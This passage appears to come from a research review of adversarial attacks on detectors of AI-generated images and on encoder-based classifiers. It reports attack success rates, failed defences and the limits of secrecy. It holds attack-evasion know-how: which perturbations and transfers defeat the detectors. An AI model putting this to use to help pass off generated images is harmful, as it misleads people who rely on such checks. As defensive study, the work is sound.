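A second score in RDD, which the main tests left out, was more promising. It measures how well the generator's denoising network handles the picture's code. On clean pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator, the score was little better than guessing, but it improved as the perturbation grew because the attack pushed the code away from anything the generator would produce. Using it made the latent-space attack much less effective but helped less against the pixel-space attack. Demchenko and colleagues didn't try an attack that also keeps this score low.

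Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, tested standard defences on AEROBLADE and on two detectors that feed reconstruction errors to a trained classifier: DIRE, which turns the picture into noise and back with a diffusion model, and LaRE², which uses a single noising step on the latent code. An attacker with full knowledge reduced the accuracy of all three to nearly zero with perturbations of up to 8/255.

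Cleaning the picture with a diffusion model before detection mostly left accuracy under attack at around 50%, no better than guessing. It also lowered accuracy without an attack to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. This defence is badly suited to the task because it removes the detail that distinguishes a photograph from a generated picture.

Adversarial training failed for DIRE, whose accuracy under attack was between 0% and 3.4%. LaRE² did better, reaching 90.3% on pictures from Flux but only 23.1% to 38.5% on those from three other generators. Jiang and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how far the attack moves the reconstruction error with the size of the error itself:

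ρ = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ / ‖φ(x)‖₂

where φ(x) is the detector's map of reconstruction errors. For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9, so the attack changed the map by almost as much as there was to measure. Retraining the classifier can't recover a signal that the attack has drowned out. LaRE² had lower values, especially on Flux.

### What the private parts protected

Keeping the head and the later task secret gave little protection against an attacker who only wanted wrong answers. It did prevent attackers who didn't know the classes from targeting one by name.

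A developer can also choose not to disclose which public encoder the system uses, but this gives uneven protection. When Lei and colleagues built perturbations on an encoder trained with the SwAV method, 93.30% reached the target on a SimCLR encoder but only 3.61% on a VIbCReg encoder. An attacker could prepare perturbations for several popular encoders and try each.

Private changes to the encoders themselves gave more protection. In one of ZePAD's tests, combining two public encoders with a private one raised accuracy under attack from 35.46% to 59.40% without adversarial training, and to 74.71% with it. Part of this protection would probably disappear if an attacker copied the finished system from a device.

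Hiding the choice of autoencoders gave the image detectors little protection, because perturbations made against one autoencoder also worked against others. Jiang and colleagues found that attacks also transferred between detection methods and left accuracy at about 50%. Accuracy fell to that level because the detectors gave every altered picture the same label. The figure therefore overstates the success of someone trying to pass off a fake, who gains nothing if that label is "fake".

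The best remaining case for secrecy is a company that never publishes its generator's autoencoder and runs the detector itself, so users have only the pictures. Demchenko and colleagues expect their attacks to be weaker in that setting but have not tested this. An attacker could still try perturbations made on a public autoencoder. Secrecy would also deny the private autoencoder to outsiders who want to check pictures.
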